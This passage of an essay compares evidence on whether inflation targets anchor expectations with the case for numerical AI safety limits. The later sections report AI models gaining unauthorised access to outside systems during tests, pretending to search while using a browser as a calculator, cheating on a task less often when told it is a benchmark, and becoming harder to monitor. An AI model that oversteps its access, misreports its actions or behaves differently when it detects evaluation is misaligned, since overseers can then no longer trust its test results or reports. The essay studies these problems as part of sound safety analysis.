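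The details are less favourable. Eight of the 23 countries had lower inflation than their twins in the first five years, which seems to be the source of the figure of a third, but the difference was statistically significant in only three: Colombia, Mexico and Poland. In a later column, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, Bhalla and his co-authors put the number of significant gains at six. In the 2023 results, inflation was also significantly higher than the twin's in Australia, Iceland, Indonesia and Thailand, though by less than half a point in Australia and Thailand.

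The twins vary in quality. Mexico's inflation after adoption was 6.8 points below its twin's, but before adoption the two had typically differed by 7.8 points, so the twin was a poor guide to what would have happened. Colombia's twin has the same problem. Poland's result is much more convincing, with a gap of 3.4 points and a typical earlier mismatch of 2.3. New Zealand had the largest gap, 7.2 points, against an earlier mismatch of 3.1, but its result failed the significance test, which according to the notes covers the entire period since adoption and not just the first five years. New Zealand, the first country to adopt a target, may therefore have gained a good deal at first, while others caught up later.

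Other research on emerging economies is more favourable to targets. *Does Inflation Targeting Make a Difference?* finds that targeting helps countries lower inflation in the long run and makes inflation respond less to oil prices and exchange rates. But the targeting countries it studied generally did no better than a control group of highly successful non-targeters, and their performance mostly moved towards that group's. Ball and Sheridan would expect the same pattern from regression to the mean. Levin and colleagues found that most emerging economies with targets brought inflation down from double to single digits, but that inflation forecasts did not fall immediately. Duggal (2026), in *Targeting inflation expectations?*, models this delay as gradual learning.

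Sethi and Mishra's *Does Inflation Targeting Enhance Economic Performance?*, one of the newer studies, covers 28 Asian economies from 1998 to 2023. It matches countries that had targets with others that seemed about equally likely to adopt one, and concludes that targeting significantly reduces inflation and currency swings, has no clear effect on growth and raises unemployment. Matching can account for differences that appear in the statistics, such as past inflation, but it can't easily account for a government's decision to get serious about inflation, which may lead both to a target and to the policies that make it achievable.

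Combining estimates from many studies hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Settling the Inflation Targeting Debate* (Balima, Kilama and Tapsoba, 2017) collected 8,059 estimates from 113 studies and, as Bhalla and colleagues report, found that authors, editors and reviewers favour results in which targeting helps. Bhalla and colleagues also noticed that the working paper described the effect on inflation as small after removing this bias, while the published version described it as large.

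The countries that economists count as targeters also differ widely in what they do. Dąbrowski, Janus and Mucha (2025), in *Shades of inflation targeting*, sorted 36 of them by how persistent their inflation was, to see whether actual policy matched declared policy. At one end are countries where above-average inflation tends to be followed by below-average inflation, as if the central bank were making up for its misses. At the other is an "uncommitted" group, where shocks linger as they might without a target. The average effect of targeting across all 36 could therefore be small even if the target strongly influenced some central banks, because others apparently don't act on theirs. But we can't tell from persistence alone whether an "uncommitted" bank was unwilling to meet its target or faced longer-lasting shocks.

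## Did inflation targets change what people expect?

Even if targets made little difference to average inflation, they could still have changed what people expected. The evidence depends on whose expectations economists measure. Professional forecasters follow the central bank as part of their job, and investors lose money when they misjudge inflation, but most managers and households rarely think about the central bank.

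### Professional forecasters

If a published inflation target constrains the central bank and people know this, their forecasts should move towards the target as soon as the bank announces it. Duggal compares this prediction with an alternative in which forecasts move more slowly.

Under rational expectations, people understand how the economy works and believe the bank. In her simulation, the bank announces a 2 percent target two years before putting it into effect. Expected inflation drops to the new level in the quarter of the announcement, and actual inflation drops with it.

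Under adaptive learning, people behave more like statisticians and correct their forecast by a fraction of their latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + κ × (actual inflation − old forecast)

Duggal sets κ, known as the gain, at 0.1. Suppose people expect 10 percent inflation, but inflation immediately falls to 2 percent and stays there. Their forecast is 9.2 percent after one quarter, 7.2 percent after a year, 5.4 percent after two years and still 3 percent after five. A credible announcement should pull forecasts below this path. She therefore tests whether forecasts fell further than the forecasters' usual response to past inflation would explain.

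The data come from a quarterly survey of forecasters between 1991 and 2019 and cover 32 countries that adopted a target at some point. Because the countries adopted targets in different years, Duggal can compare each adopter with countries that had not yet done so. She drops nine countries where inflation had exceeded 50 percent, which leaves 23.

In the two years after an announcement, the estimated effect on one-year-ahead forecasts is small, around half a percentage point, and changes sign from quarter to quarter. After the target takes effect, the estimates also hover around zero for about a year and then drift down, but the 95 percent confidence intervals include zero throughout. Actual inflation does not respond to the announcement either, but it falls by a small and statistically significant amount in the first three quarters after the target takes effect. Forecasts still show no clear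 response when Duggal controls for past inflation, the distance between inflation and the first target, and the central bank's transparency.

Inflation therefore moved before expectations did, and Duggal concludes that central banks build credibility by delivering lower inflation. The sceptics predicted this. It also fits the view that an announcement works immediately only if the bank has already earned trust, which many of these banks had not.

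The result is weaker evidence against targets than it seems, partly because many forecasts had little room to fall. In at least nine of the 23 countries, including Germany, Norway and the United States, the average inflation forecast before the target was below 3 percent. Japan adopted its target to raise inflation, so a believable target would have raised forecasts there and offset falls elsewhere. New Zealand, Canada, Britain, Sweden and Australia are not in the sample.

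Small effects could also add up. Each estimate measures how far forecasts departed from their usual path in a single quarter. If κ is 0.1 and a target lowers forecasts by an extra 0.1 points every quarter, they will be almost 0.6 points lower after two years. But a quarterly effect of 0.1 points would be hard to detect with estimates this imprecise. One-year-ahead forecasts are also as weak a test of anchoring here as in Ball and Sheridan's study.

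Duggal also checked whether forecasters changed how strongly they reacted to their own errors, and concluded that there was no systematic break because most countries show no statistically significant change. But after the target took effect, the reaction weakened in 27 of the 32 countries, significantly so in 11, and did not strengthen significantly in any. In Hungary, for example, when inflation was one point above the forecast, forecasters raised their next forecast by 0.33 points before the target and by 0.15 points after it.

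This looks like anchoring, since forecasters with anchored expectations should react less to each surprise. But it might have happened without targets, because shocks to inflation became shorter-lived in many countries during these years, and a sensible forecaster would have reacted less to them anyway. This check has no comparison group, so it can't rule that out. Still, a target can change how much forecasts move without changing their average level, and studies of financial markets look for a change in movement.

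### Investors

Investors reveal their expectations through bond prices. An ordinary government bond pays fixed sums, while an inflation-indexed bond pays more as prices rise. The gap between the two yields, known as inflation compensation, is roughly the inflation that investors expect plus a payment for the risk of being wrong. Economists can calculate the compensation for a single distant year. If it averages 2.5 percent a year over ten years and 2.4 percent over the first nine, compensation for the tenth year is about 10 × 2.5 − 9 × 2.4, or 3.4 percent.

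If investors trust the central bank to return inflation to target, last month's price figures should barely change what they expect inflation to be a decade from now. If the compensation they demand for inflation in that year jumps whenever the figures surprise them, their expectations are not anchored.

Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, applied this test to the United States, which had no target at the time, and to Britain and Sweden, which did. Bundick, Smith and Van der Meer (2024) report in *Maintaining the Anchor* that the 2010 paper found that, before 2005, American inflation compensation for the year beginning nine years ahead responded to economic news. In Britain, the same measure stopped responding to surprises in retail prices after May 1997. The Swedish evidence also favoured targeting.

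Britain had an inflation target from October 1992, but the chancellor set interest rates until May 1997, when the government handed that decision to the Bank of England. Investors stopped reacting to price surprises only after that. The target had been in place for more than four years by then, which may have earned some of their trust, but the timing suggests that a published number also needs an institution to back it.

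The US Federal Reserve was already independent when it announced a 2 percent inflation target in January 2012. Bundick and Smith found that inflation compensation for a distant year reacted to surprises in consumer prices before 2012 but not afterwards. Duggal studied the same announcement and found no distinct change in one-year-ahead inflation forecasts.

These two findings are compatible. American forecasters already expected fairly low inflation, so the announcement gave them little reason to change their forecast for the coming year. Investors could still become surer of where inflation would settle in the long run and stop revising that view after every monthly release. The market studies mostly cover rich countries with well-established central banks, whereas Duggal's sample includes Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, where people had better reasons to wait for results. But the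 American evidence is a single before-and-after comparison, and something other than the announcement may have calmed investors after 2012.

Anchoring can also fail in countries that have targets. Bundick and colleagues found that long-term British interest rates responded to inflation surprises between January 2004 and May 2021. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the period, not to how they measured expectations. The new period began just after the government lowered the target from 2.5 to 2 percent and switched it to a different price index. Long-term rates in Norway and Japan also responded before the pandemic, by roughly 0.05 percentage points for each percentage point of surprise.

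Even responses this small can add up, because in the model that Bundick and colleagues use, more than half of any shift in long-run expectations remains after ten years. Twelve monthly upward surprises of half a point each would raise long-run expectations by about 0.3 points.

### Managers and households

Firms set prices and negotiate wages, so their expectations should matter most for inflation. *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations* (Kumar, Coibion and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of managers in New Zealand, where the central bank had been targeting inflation for about 25 years. The researchers recruited 3,153 firms in the first wave, which began in September 2013, and went back to some of them in four later waves. The target at the time was 1 to 3 percent, with a midpoint of 2 percent.

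In the third quarter of 2014, when the latest inflation figure was 1.6 percent, three groups gave these forecasts. The spread is the standard deviation of the answers, in percentage points.

| Group | Forecast for next year | Spread | Average forecast for next 5 to 10 years | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 1.9 percent | 0.2 | 2.1 percent | Not available |
| Households | 3.5 percent | 2.2 | 4.1 percent | 2.8 |
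| Managers | 4.3 percent | 2.5 | 3.4 percent | 2.4 |

The Reserve Bank's household survey asked for forecasts only from people who said they understood what inflation meant, about half of those surveyed, so households look better informed than they were. Kumar and colleagues asked every manager in their survey for a forecast.

About a fifth of managers forecast 2 percent for the long run, and another fifth forecast 5 percent. Many changed their one-year forecast by five points or more between survey waves, although inflation was stable. For each extra point in a manager's one-year forecast, the long-run forecast was on average 0.7 points higher. Kumar and colleagues would have expected 0.1 to 0.2 points if expectations were anchored.

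Most managers didn't know the target, so disbelief in it is unlikely to be the main explanation. Asked to pick the Reserve Bank's main objective from a list of five, 31 percent chose low and stable inflation. If those who didn't know guessed at random, about 14 percent knew the answer. Only 12 percent named 2 percent as the rate the bank was trying to achieve, and 36 percent named a rate above 5 percent. Asked who the governor was, more managers picked the previous governor than the current one.

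Managers nevertheless had faith in the bank. In a small final wave, 49 out of 50 said that it could control inflation over the next five to ten years. Their forecasts also tended to follow whatever target they believed it had:

| Target the manager named | Share of managers | Average long-run forecast | What they thought inflation had been over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 15 percent | 2.2 percent | 2.6 percent |
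| 2 percent | 12 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 3 percent | 10 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 4 percent | 11 percent | 4.1 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 5 percent | 15 percent | 4.1 percent | 6.1 percent |
| 8 percent | 9 percent | 4.8 percent | 6.6 percent |
| 10 percent or more | 5 percent | 5.0 percent | 8.2 percent |

Among the managers who named 2 percent, 89 percent expected long-run inflation between 1 and 3 percent. So the target seems to anchor the expectations of people who know it.

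The last column suggests a different interpretation. Managers who named the right target also had a better idea of recent inflation, and anyone who knows that inflation has been low for years can forecast 2 percent without having heard of a target. An experiment by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kumar avoids this problem by telling managers what the target was. The managers then tended to revise their forecasts towards it, especially if they had been very unsure beforehand. This is the best evidence that the number itself can influence firms once their managers have been told what it is.

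Most managers had little reason to find out for themselves. The majority used their inflation expectations mainly for personal shopping, not business decisions. Almost nine in ten said their own shopping was very or extremely important for judging inflation, and three-quarters said the same of petrol prices. Those who named the correct target were willing to pay about $200 a year for professional inflation forecasts, roughly twice as much as managers who thought the target was 7 percent or more. Managers knew more about the target if their firms had more competitors, and less if their firms sold more abroad.

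Lars Svensson pointed to evidence more favorable to the Reserve Bank. In the bank's Survey of Expectations, respondents had expected inflation only slightly above the actual rate for much of the targeting period. Kumar and colleagues replied that this survey was small and unrepresentative. In mid-2015, 91 of its 114 respondents came from financial and business services, and nearly all the firms had more than 100 employees, compared with fewer than 1 percent of New Zealand firms.

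Both surveys may be accurate about the people they reached. Which survey matters more for inflation depends partly on who sets prices. Large companies set more prices than small ones, so counting firms equally probably overstates how much ignorance mattered. But the Reserve Bank's survey can't show that the typical manager's expectations were anchored.

Alan King's *Does New Zealand's inflation target anchor long-term expectations?* (2022) found a similar division. King used survey data to examine whether people's forecasts converged on the target as they looked further ahead. The combined forecasts did, and so did those of most individual professional economists and financial forecasters. The evidence from other sectors was mixed, and business forecasters seemed to pay more attention to the Reserve Bank's past results than to its target.

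That habit can also keep inflation below target. If inflation stays at 1 percent for several years, people who judge by results will come to expect 1 percent, which makes it harder for the central bank to get back to the 2 percent target. King suggests this could have contributed to periods of persistently low inflation.

Kumar and colleagues found the same patterns outside New Zealand, in surveys of American consumers, who also had great difficulty identifying the head of the Federal Reserve.

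### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

After the pandemic, inflation in rich countries reached its highest rates since the 1980s, a much harder test for targets than the calm 1990s that Ball and Sheridan studied.

Bundick and colleagues repeated the test of distant interest rates in nine rich economies with targets: the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Sweden, Switzerland, Norway, Australia and New Zealand. They measured how far rates moved on days when an inflation release differed from the median forecast. During the surge, they found no statistically significant response in any of the nine. Compared with the years before, the estimated response fell in five countries and rose in four. Only Switzerland's rise was large enough to matter, and it became statistically significant when they accounted for changes in energy prices.

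The surge provided few monthly releases to study, so researchers might have found no response only because they had too little data. To check this, Bundick and colleagues simulated an economy in which expectations became unanchored after 111 months, and their method detected the change using only 45 more months of data. The real data may be noisier than their simulation, but in most of the countries the estimates did not move in the direction that would suggest unanchored expectations.

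They link this outcome to what investors expected central banks to do. After August 2020, investors at first saw most of the nine central banks as less responsive to inflation. As inflation climbed further above target, they came to expect stronger increases in interest rates. This happened both for the Federal Reserve, which had just changed its framework, and for banks that had kept theirs. Inflation then came down with very little rise in unemployment, and in the model of Bundick and colleagues, anchored expectations account for an important part of that result.

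But all nine countries had targets, so the study can't show that countries without them did worse. *Monetary policy frameworks away from the ELB* (De Fiore, Mojon and colleagues, 2023) reports that expectations stayed well anchored in advanced economies whatever their monetary framework.

*Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge* (Imam and Poghosyan, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, between 33 countries with targets and 37 without. Average inflation peaked at about 9 percent in both groups. Relative to each country's own average, inflation rose by similar amounts in 2022 and then fell somewhat faster in the countries without targets, even though central banks with targets had raised interest rates more.

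Expectations also changed similarly in countries with and without inflation targets. In a policy brief on the same research, Imam and Poghosyan (2025) report that expected inflation for the year ahead rose by about one percentage point in both groups, while longer-term expectations remained stable. This pattern is close to the definition of anchoring. Using data from before the surge, Bhalla and colleagues also found that countries with and without targets differed little on average in how well expectations were anchored.

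Imam and Poghosyan credit decisive action and clear communication, not formal frameworks, for keeping expectations stable. Their comparison supports the claim about frameworks better than the claim about action and communication. If raising interest rates decisively kept expectations stable, the central banks with targets should have had an advantage, since they raised rates by more, but they had none. Both groups may have benefited from a reputation that central banks had built over decades of low inflation.

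The two groups also differed less than their labels suggest. Of the 37 countries without targets, 19 had explicitly pegged their currency to another, which is also a public commitment to a number. The main comparison counted the United States and Switzerland as non-targeters, although reclassifying them and Singapore as targeters made little difference. Imam and Poghosyan also left out Ghana, Guatemala, Moldova, Turkey and Uganda, which officially had targets but already had inflation above 10 percent before the shock. That is reasonable for a study of how working targets perform during a shock, but it removes five cases in which a published target had apparently failed to control inflation.

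In the same study, countries whose laws gave the central bank more independence had lower inflation before 2022, then a sharper initial surge than other countries, and the gap closed only by late 2023. Imam and Poghosyan suggest that past credibility may have made these banks complacent, trusting expectations to stay anchored and waiting too long to act.

Less attentive people seem to have revised their expectations in response to the inflation they saw more than to central banks' guidance. Imam and Poghosyan cite two 2025 studies, one by Coibion and Gorodnichenko and another by D'Acunto and colleagues, which found that expectations became more backward-looking during the inflation surge.

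### Three ways for a target to fail as an anchor

Targets did not reliably anchor expectations. Announcing a target did little by itself to persuade professional forecasters, who came to believe in it later, after seeing results. Investors' long-run expectations were often stable where there was a target, but a target was not enough to keep them stable in Britain, Norway and Japan before the pandemic, and it was not clearly necessary in 2022.

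Most managers and households never learned what the inflation target was. Making the target more credible would do little to change their expectations, since the few who know it mostly believe it already. To influence the rest, a central bank would have to make the target known to people who learn about inflation from prices at the supermarket and the petrol station.

An inflation target may not need to change what people expect in order to keep inflation low. New Zealand's managers were forecasting inflation of 4 to 6 percent for the coming year when the actual rate was between 1 and 1.6 percent. The Reserve Bank kept inflation low even though most of the managers setting prices could not have said what its target was.

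## How AI developers differ from central banks

The Department of Statistics published New Zealand's price index every quarter, so the Reserve Bank could not ignore inflation, even though the country's managers could ignore the target. All the research on inflation targets depends on figures like these. AI developers have no comparable series for the harm they most want to prevent. A model's everyday mistakes may be common enough to count, but people might not observe a severe accident until it is too late for a published number to help. This lack of data is the main reason to doubt that the evidence on inflation targets applies to AI developers.

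### Failures too rare to count

Suppose a developer promises that its model will give dangerous help in fewer than one in a million conversations, then tests it *n* times without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, which for large *n* is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.)

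*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of trials without a failure needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below a modest limit. It takes 29 trials for a limit of 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million.

Many good models would fail this test. A model that fails once in two million conversations is twice as safe as promised, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. The developer can allow a few failures, but then it needs more trials to support the same claim:

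| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in a million | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 2 million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22 percent |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31 percent |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39 percent |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 57 percent |

Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. When a trial reports no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

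AI developers' reports can be hard to interpret in this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' published zero or near-zero results and found that the counts meant different things. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. Readers therefore can't put these counts straight into the 3/*n* formula. A reported 0 percent without the number of trials is even less informative, since 4 failures in 1,000 also rounds to 0 percent.

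Even failures that have already happened are hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic found three of the incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan had missed some transcripts with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

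Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, mainly because the second search included a huge number of transcripts in which the model probably had no opportunity to do the same thing. A promise about such a rate means little until the developer specifies the denominator. For rare and severe failures, a published number is therefore a much weaker constraint than an inflation target.

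### Tests and real use

The 3/*n* calculation also assumes that the trials are random draws from the conversations the model will have after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives three reasons why test questions don't meet this assumption: tests may leave out whole kinds of use, test writers pick questions that are likely to cause trouble, and models can often recognise tests. A failure rate on such questions could be far above or far below the rate in real use. Rewording the questions doesn't help much, because a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the next safely too, so three million variations on a thousand questions are not three million independent trials.

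In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more representative test. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then checked the forecasts against real conversations. They report that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

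Some forecasts were much less accurate. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" (using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search) 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked in that model, their method was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although it was usually more accurate where the rate changed substantially.

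This is still the closest thing AI developers have to an inflation figure. A developer could promise fewer than 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, forecast whether the next model would comply, and publish the actual rate a few weeks after release. For common failures, such a target would differ from an inflation target but would not necessarily be weaker.

A numerical target based on simulated conversations would not cover catastrophes, because they are too rare to measure this way. OpenAI says its simulation approach can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

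Anyone can see prices in a shop, but the developer holds the conversations people have with its AI. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) observes that people mostly use AI in private, so public complaints reveal less about AI than about social media posts. Williams and colleagues tested forecasts that an outsider could make from a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to catch a developer that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that narrowly misses its limit.

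### Goodhart's law

A developer that promises a test score has a reason to raise the score, and doing so may not improve the model. The general problem is named after Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

The Bank of England had found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, and expected that it could use this to control the money supply. In 1971 the authorities abolished ceilings on bank lending and planned to rely more on interest rates. But banks, now free to compete, bid for deposits and lent much more. Over the next two years the broad money supply grew by roughly a quarter annually, far faster than the old relationship implied. Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control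 purposes".

The regularity had described how banks and their customers behaved under the old rules, and the new policy changed that behaviour. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Inflation targets are less prone to this than money targets were. Unless somebody falsifies the statistics, a central bank can hardly lower measured inflation without lowering actual inflation. A safety test score is less closely tied to what it is meant to measure. Among models not prepared for a particular test, those that refuse more of its dangerous questions may well refuse more in real use too. But once a developer has promised a score, it will work on whatever the test measures, and the score may no longer predict how the model behaves in real use.

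xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions shows how this could happen. The company drew up a list of critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, and uses filters that look for those narrow topics in conversations. It measures compliance with its own set of biology and chemistry questions. If the questions cover the same topics as the filters, a low score shows that the filters work on the list, but it is weak evidence about dangerous steps that the list leaves out. The promise would still have done some good, since the company would have had to build working filters.

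A developer can also mislead itself without preparing a model specially for the test. A model with a true failure rate of 7 percent has about a one-in-six chance of passing a 100-question test that requires a rate below 5 percent. If the developer trains ten such versions and tests each once, the chance that at least one passes is 83 percent. An engineer who picks that version may sincerely believe it is the safest, though all ten have the same true failure rate.

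Goodhart's law weakens a promised test score, and the usual and best remedy is to keep the test secret and replace it often. This makes it harder to train for the test, but then "below 5 percent" refers to a different test each year, and outsiders can't tell whether a model has improved or the questions have become easier. Statistics offices also change the goods in the price index, but they publish the method.

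### Models that notice tests

Goodhart's law concerns people who respond to a policy, but in AI the model being tested can respond as well. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of simulated ones. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

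Other evidence suggests that newer models do think about whether they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its tests, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases whether it might be undergoing an evaluation. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

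A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a figure more closely tied to behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and in 43 percent of transcripts a judge model linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32 percent. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

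*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured how often a model cheats when it is told that a task comes from a benchmark. The task offered a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when a line added to the instructions said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and it tested only one very obvious trap. But if Anthropic had promised a cheating rate below 10 percent on this task, Fable 5.2 would have met the limit only with the added line.

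Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models, acting as agents, reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true aim moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false aim moved the rate substantially in the other. A test score can therefore also make a model look less safe than it is, and a fixed adjustment to the score can't correct for test awareness.

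Suppose a model gives dangerous answers 1 percent of the time when it classifies a conversation as a test and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, and that it wrongly classifies 5 percent of real conversations as tests. A developer that based its promise on tests the model recognised would promise a rate of about 1 percent, but the rate in real conversations would be about 19 percent.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Score on the test | Rate in real use |
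|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent |
| 30 percent | 14.3 percent | 19 percent |
| 96 percent | 1.8 percent | 19 percent |

With a limit of 5 percent, the developer would go from clearly failing to easily passing, although its model had become no safer in use. The same score would therefore mean different things for successive models. This matters because models' awareness of tests can change quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from near-zero awareness to almost the level of American models within a few months.

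Asking more questions does not solve the problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if harm is rare enough, finding no failures in a test of feasible size cannot provide informative evidence of safety, however varied the questions. It then argues that the problem is worse if a model adopts one way of behaving whenever it detects a test. All the answers then reflect that one way of behaving, so the thousandth question adds little to what the first hundred revealed.

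xAI's framework itself warns that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test, but the company sets its limits without any allowance for this. A promised score would be more useful if the developer also had to report how far it moved when the model received hints that it was or wasn't in a test. Without that, test awareness makes the number weaker than any inflation target based on honest statistics, because prices do not depend on whether a statistician is collecting them.

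### Rivals and profit

A central bank that holds inflation at 2 percent doesn't lose business to a neighbour that allows 6 percent. If anything, people prefer to keep their savings in the more stable currency. A developer that holds a model back for two months may lose customers to a rival that releases on time.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways for developers to set their limits. A fixed limit is clear, but it can put a developer that keeps to it at a disadvantage when others are laxer. A marginal limit allows whatever adds little to the risk from models that are already available, which can lead to "risk creep". For example, if each new model may be 10 percent riskier than the most dangerous one on the market, the permitted risk can rise by a factor of 2.6 after ten releases, even if every developer keeps its commitments.

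A numerical target that rival developers share might work better than one each sets for itself. Suppose two developers each earn 10 per period if both hold back unsafe models. If only one releases early, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. If both release early, they earn 7 each. In a single period, each developer earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. If they expect to meet again, each can promise to hold back for as long as the other does. A developer that breaks this arrangement gains 4 once and loses 3 in every later period, so breaking it isn't worthwhile if the developer values each period at 0.57 or more of the one before.

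The arrangement needs a limit that both developers can observe, and a precise number suits this better than a phrase like "meaningful uplift". Rivals also have the expertise and the motive to spot a breach. Competition therefore makes one developer's promise weaker than a central bank's, but it could make a common number stronger, at least among a few patient companies. In a group of ten, one impatient company may be enough to ruin the arrangement.

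The pursuit of profit changes who gains from a broken promise. In Barro and Gordon's model, citizens share the brief gain from surprise inflation. A private developer keeps much of the gain from an early release, while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a release earns $20 million and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. But a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million, and the release is profitable for the company.

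This makes a voluntary target weaker, but it may make an enforceable one stronger. Athey and colleagues object that punishing a central bank also hurts the public. That objection doesn't apply to a fine that the government collects, so the government can threaten harsher penalties, though no fine can exceed what the company can pay.

### Harm that cannot be undone

When inflation rises above the target, the central bank can raise interest rates to bring it back down, as many did after 2022. The episode is harmful, but people learn how seriously the bank takes its target, and the bank can learn from its mistakes. Reputation disciplines the bank only because people can reward or punish it in the next period.

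The Frontier Model Forum says the harms that safety frameworks address may be instantaneous or irreversible, often with too little warning for a developer to react. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, the developer can't undo the harm by doing better next year. The public may not learn that a developer's safety promise was worthless until the harm it was supposed to prevent has happened.

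When a miss can cause irreversible harm, punishing it afterward is a weaker form of discipline. There is also more reason to set a limit beforehand, because trial and error is too dangerous a way to find out how much testing is enough. A central bank can aim for 2 percent, sometimes land above or below it and still be doing its job, and under average inflation targeting it tries to offset one miss with another. An AI developer cannot offset a catastrophe with ten years of unusually good safety results, so its number has to be a ceiling, and it has to check that it is under the ceiling before release.

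Many failures that developers measure are reversible, though. If a model cheats on a programming task or makes up a source, someone can correct the work and the developer can retrain the model. For such failures, a developer can publish a limit, miss it, explain why and improve, much as a central bank does. They would therefore provide the fairest test for the kind of effect that economists have studied. But keeping these limits would not show that the same company would keep a limit on catastrophic risk, where it gets no comparable feedback.

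### No counterpart to the wage-setter

In the worked example of a central bank without a penalty, when wage-setters lower their inflation forecasts by one point, actual inflation falls by a third of a point. AI has no counterpart to this, because customers' trust doesn't lower a model's failure rate.

AI developers have no wage-setters to persuade, so their numerical limits lack one of the two ways in which an inflation target might work. But a distrusted central bank has to accept lost output while it waits for people to believe it, whereas a distrusted developer can meet its limit immediately if it has the technical means. The lack of an effect on wage-setters may also matter less than it seems, because New Zealand's inflation stayed low while most of the country's managers didn't know the target. If the number helped there, it must have done so mainly through what the Reserve Bank did.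 That part of the evidence could carry over to a developer, so the absence of wage-setters changes how the number works more than it weakens its effect.

The effect of expectations on inflation has partial counterparts in AI safety. Attackers may not try to get past a model's protections if they believe those protections are strong, and a developer may keep its own limit if it believes a rival will do the same. Published commitments might also affect the models being tested. If later models are trained on public documents that explain what a promised test is meant to measure, the announcement itself could change their scores, given how strongly Hsu and Arnesen's agents reacted to being told a test's aim. Nobody has shown that a published safety commitment has had this effect.

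### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

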